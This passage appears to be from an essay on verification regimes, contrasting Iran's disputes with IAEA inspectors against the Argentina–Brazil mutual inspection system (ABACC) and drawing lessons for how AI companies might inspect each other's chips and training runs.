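A state can use the rule to get some protection against spies, but it can also use it to remove inspectors for being too effective. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experts in uranium enrichment. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023), who heads the IAEA, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the rules formally allowed it.

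Iran said it had barred inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said that Iran had excluded all the French and German inspectors, and that there were already no Americans or Britons. Iran apparently excluded the inspectors more for their nationality than for anything they had done.

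The dispute escalated sharply in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. That autumn Iran allowed inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not into the bombed ones at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end it. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that Grossi wanted strict checks on Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon.

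Those checks have not taken place. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's other conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

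ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian report, says that Tehran also believes the United States has access to inspectors' information and sees no guarantee that Washington won't use it to plan strikes. The report does not show that this has happened. A Revolutionary Guard adviser claimed that Grossi, who is Argentine, "is Israeli" and threatened that he would get what he deserved (Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi*, 2026).

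The fear of attack makes Iran's refusal harder to interpret. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that 5% of innocent states and 60% of guilty ones would refuse inspections when they are safe. A refusal is then 12 times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one. If inspections might lead to air strikes, perhaps 60% of innocent states and 90% of guilty ones would refuse, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Fear of attack does not fully explain Iran's refusal, since Iran was already excluding experienced inspectors two years before the bombing.

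### What an inspector's knowledge is worth to an enemy

The IAEA most wants to find Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran had 440.9 kg of it in June 2025, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to establish what has happened to it since.

If inspectors found it all in one tunnel and sealed it, other countries would have less reason to fear that Iran was secretly making a bomb. But anyone who learned the tunnel's location would know where to strike. Iran's enemies already know where Natanz and Fordow are, but not exactly what survived the bombing, so even a visit to a well-known site could reveal whether they needed to attack it again.

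The IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, but it can give some details to its board, on which the United States sits. The agency could perhaps publish the amount of uranium without the location. That would reassure only governments that trusted the inspectors' count, and Iran would still have to trust the inspectors with the location. Iran could instead bring the uranium to a site everyone knows about, but its enemies could then bomb it there.

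An assessor searching an AI company for undisclosed systems would pose a similar risk. A list of the company's most capable models and the buildings that house them would help a rival judge the danger, but it would also help a thief or saboteur.

The more complete an inspection is, the more an enemy can gain from its results. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began before they could. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material. Inspectors cannot check the plant until Iran tells them where it is, and Iran fears this information would reach the countries that bombed it.

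## Argentina and Brazil: rivals who inspect each other

Since 1992, Argentina and Brazil have each sent their own people into the other's nuclear plants. That leaves them less uncertain than Iran, which cannot be sure which governments learn what the IAEA's inspectors see. Argentina and Brazil started as rivals with secret uranium programmes, so their arrangement looks like a model for others. Antonio Oliveira, an Argentine official of the joint agency that runs it, told the news agency IPS that it could help India and Pakistan, the two Koreas or the Middle East. Its usefulness there depends partly on how much Argentina and Brazil had feared each other.

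### Two secret programmes

For most of the 1970s the two countries quarrelled over Itaipu, a huge dam on the Paraná River, just upstream of the Argentine border. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) questioned former officials from both sides about those years, with declassified documents at hand. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Felipe Lampreia recalled that his country's officers had trained to see Argentina as the most likely enemy. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, with more work, material for a bomb.

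Argentina enriched uranium before Brazil did. In November 1983, after warning Brazil in a presidential letter, it announced that it had done so at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept hidden. A Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires then studied the plant's energy supply and concluded that it could not power enough compressors to enrich much uranium. Brazil could therefore roughly estimate the limits of the threat without inspecting the plant. An AI operator might do the same by estimating how much electricity reaches a rival's data centre.

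Brazil's army, navy and air force each had their own nuclear laboratories. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the air force had drilled two shafts at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, for testing nuclear explosives. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who handled nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, remembered that Argentina asked for nothing more because relations were so good. A government preparing a test would have given the same explanation, so Argentina was relying on what it already believed about Brazil.

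Much of that goodwill came from two civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, who had taken over from military governments. In March 1985 Alfonsín's government proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear sites. Brazil refused, but later agreed to a working group. That autumn Brazilian military planes twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. When the presidents first met, a month later, Alfonsín offered on the spot to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney.

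Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. In 1987, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium too, before Brazil announced it publicly. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988. In November, Sarney went to Ezeiza, where Argentina was learning to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

A president's guided tour is weak evidence because his hosts can hide whatever they like, but technicians began visiting too. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised Sarney against opening a plant to Alfonsín because he feared that one visit would create pressure for more openness, and it did. In November 1990 their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 the two countries signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control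 of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it.

### Brazilians in Argentina, Argentines in Brazil

The central rule is that each country's inspectors examine the other's plants. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the inspectors work most of the time in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions.

Each government nominates its own inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. The inspected side therefore has some say in who comes, as Iran does with the IAEA, but it cannot refuse every inspector from the other country without ending the arrangement. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians plans the inspections and evaluates the results. The formal verdict belongs to both countries, but a Brazilian engineer who has measured Argentina's uranium also returns home with firsthand knowledge of what was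 there.

| In 2024 | Plants in Argentina | Plants in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors called up | 27 Brazilians | 28 Argentines |
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections among these | 2 | 15 |
| Days of work by inspectors | 156 | 387 |

The two countries do not undergo equal amounts of inspection in any one year. In 2024, Argentine inspectors spent more time in Brazil than Brazilian inspectors spent in Argentina, largely because a Brazilian power station was moving used fuel into dry storage, which they had to watch almost continuously from April to September. ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025, with 98 inspectors available.

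The IAEA also inspects, under an agreement it signed with the two countries and ABACC in December 1991. The two agencies inspect jointly and share some cameras, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. This matters to outsiders because Argentina and Brazil could have agreed to overlook each other's secrets, which would be hard to tell from ABACC's reports alone.

### What Brazil covered up at Resende

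The IAEA's role led to the hardest test of the system. In 2004 Brazil was building a plant at Resende to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium from heavier. IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant hidden from view. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil claimed that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors would steal the design. It offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area.

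The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme. In October 2004, the *Science* article *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it to do so. It added that any settlement would set a precedent for Iran.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), inspectors who visited on 19 October reportedly saw the pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges. The two sides settled late that year. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes a compromise that apparently let Brazil cover the bearings in the first part of the plant. Brazil said the bearings gave it a commercial advantage because its machines used two magnetic ones instead of one.

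The compromise was sensible. To make bomb material, Brazil would have had to connect the centrifuges differently or pass the uranium through them more times. Inspectors might detect either change by examining the pipes or sampling the uranium, whereas the bearings mainly affect how well each machine spins. But not seeing the whole machine makes it harder for inspectors to estimate how much it can enrich, and so how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced. A country with a weapons programme could also plead commercial secrecy, so Brazil's refusal was weak evidence of whether it had one.

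### Uranium that goes to sea

A second, longer-running dispute is over the nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil's navy wants, which it says will carry only conventional torpedoes. Inspectors can recount uranium in a store, but a navy will not want to tell them where its submarine is or let them study the reactor. A government could therefore divert uranium and claim that it was on board.

Article 13 of the agreement with the IAEA allows special procedures for nuclear material while a submarine or a prototype reactor is using it. Brazil asked to begin discussing them in December 2021, according to IAEA (2024). The talks still had no end date in March 2026, when Alexandre Rabello de Faria, the admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear work, spoke to Correio Braziliense for *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Some at the IAEA wanted Brazil to accept an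 additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but the admiral opposed it.

The navy does not expect to launch the submarine until 2037, so there is time to reach a deal. President Lula visited the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó in August 2026 and promised to fund the project. He said a country of Brazil's size could not spend its whole life with its head bowed, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행*.

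### Did inspection create the trust?

Historians disagree about how close Argentina and Brazil came to a nuclear arms race. Some think that by the end of the 1970s each government was seriously worried about the other's nuclear aims. Others think that neither country could have built a bomb soon, and that both resented American efforts to deny them technology more than they feared each other.

The newer evidence favours the second group. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that neither country was close to a full weapons programme and that foreign intelligence agencies overestimated both. Some Brazilian officers wanted a bomb, but *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that they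 never had much influence. The navy, which argued against weapons, won the struggle for money and control.

This history calls for some caution because much of the testimony comes from retired diplomats who are proud of what they achieved. Mallea and colleagues warn that such witnesses tend to smooth over the story, partly because both countries use their cooperation to fend off more intrusive outside inspections. Experts and officials who met in Israel in 1996 had treated the Cachimbo shafts as a serious worry at the time. In 1983, neither country could read the documents that now make the other look harmless.

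ABACC probably didn't create the trust between Argentina and Brazil. By the time its inspectors started work, the two countries had settled the dam dispute (1979), signed a nuclear cooperation agreement (1980), told each other about their enrichment plants before announcing them publicly, and shown those plants to each other's presidents. Mallea and colleagues broadly agree with the political scientist Jacques Hymans that the inspection system was "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust. They add that it could still restrain later leaders who wanted to change course.

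Democracy is also only a partial explanation. The political scientist Etel Solingen is among those who argue that the main breakthroughs came only under civilian governments. But two generals, João Figueiredo of Brazil and Jorge Videla of Argentina, signed the 1980 agreement. The generals may have started the talks, with civilian governments later opening the plants. The visits of 1987 and 1988 also complicate the explanation, because they were a kind of inspection and probably created some of the trust that made the formal system possible.

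The answer matters to anyone who hopes to copy ABACC, because the same inspection is more likely to provide enough reassurance if the rivals already partly trust each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a clean inspection is five times as likely if the neighbour is harmless as if it isn't. A government that starts with a probability of 0.8 that its neighbour is harmless ends at about 0.95, above the 0.9 that a cautious rival needed in the earlier example. One that starts at 0.2 ends at only 0.56. Argentina in 1991 was surely closer to the first case, while Washington and Beijing may be closer to the second. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether the lessons apply to countries that are enemies and not just rivals.

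### What two AI operators could borrow

If two AI operators copied ABACC, each would send its own engineers into the other's offices and data centres. Each operator would have most reason to believe its own inspectors, and would find it easier to admit its rival's if it could send its own in return. Anthropic and OpenAI examined each other's models in 2025, but only models that the public could already use. Reciprocal visits would also discourage abuse, because an operator whose engineers stole a secret could expect its rival to do the same or refuse further visits.

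Mutual inspection works best if both sides have about as much to lose. Brazil turned down the idea when an American congressman suggested it in 1977 and when Argentina proposed it in 1985. Rubens Ricupero, the envoy whom Sarney sent to Alfonsín, thought Brazil's own success with enrichment made agreement easier, because it was "as if we had tied the game". Before that success, Brazil's nuclear establishment had been reluctant to accept limits that might leave it permanently behind. With AI, the side that is ahead may be more reluctant, because inspectors could learn more from it. Since CAISI found Chinese models behind American ones, two American companies with similar models would be better candidates for mutual inspection than the United States and China.

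Argentina and Brazil cooperated partly to reassure each other, but also because both wanted to keep more intrusive outsiders away. Two AI companies might likewise agree to inspect each other in the hope of avoiding government inspections. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of their intentions, and a third company would want an outside body like the IAEA to check that they had not been too lenient with each other.

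Inspectors also need something to count. At the end of 2025, ABACC was tracking 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Uranium that leaves one place must turn up in another, and moving it takes effort. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, so counting copies would prove very little. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Inspectors could count them and seal the idle ones, but they couldn't tell by looking at a working chip which model it was training.

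Finally, inspections have to protect the host's secrets. An engineer who walks past a covered centrifuge doesn't learn enough to build one, but she could remember an AI training method. Two operators could try to adapt the Resende compromise by showing visitors how much computing each project used and which networks it could reach, but not the code or training data. That might expose a large hidden training run, though probably not a short one.
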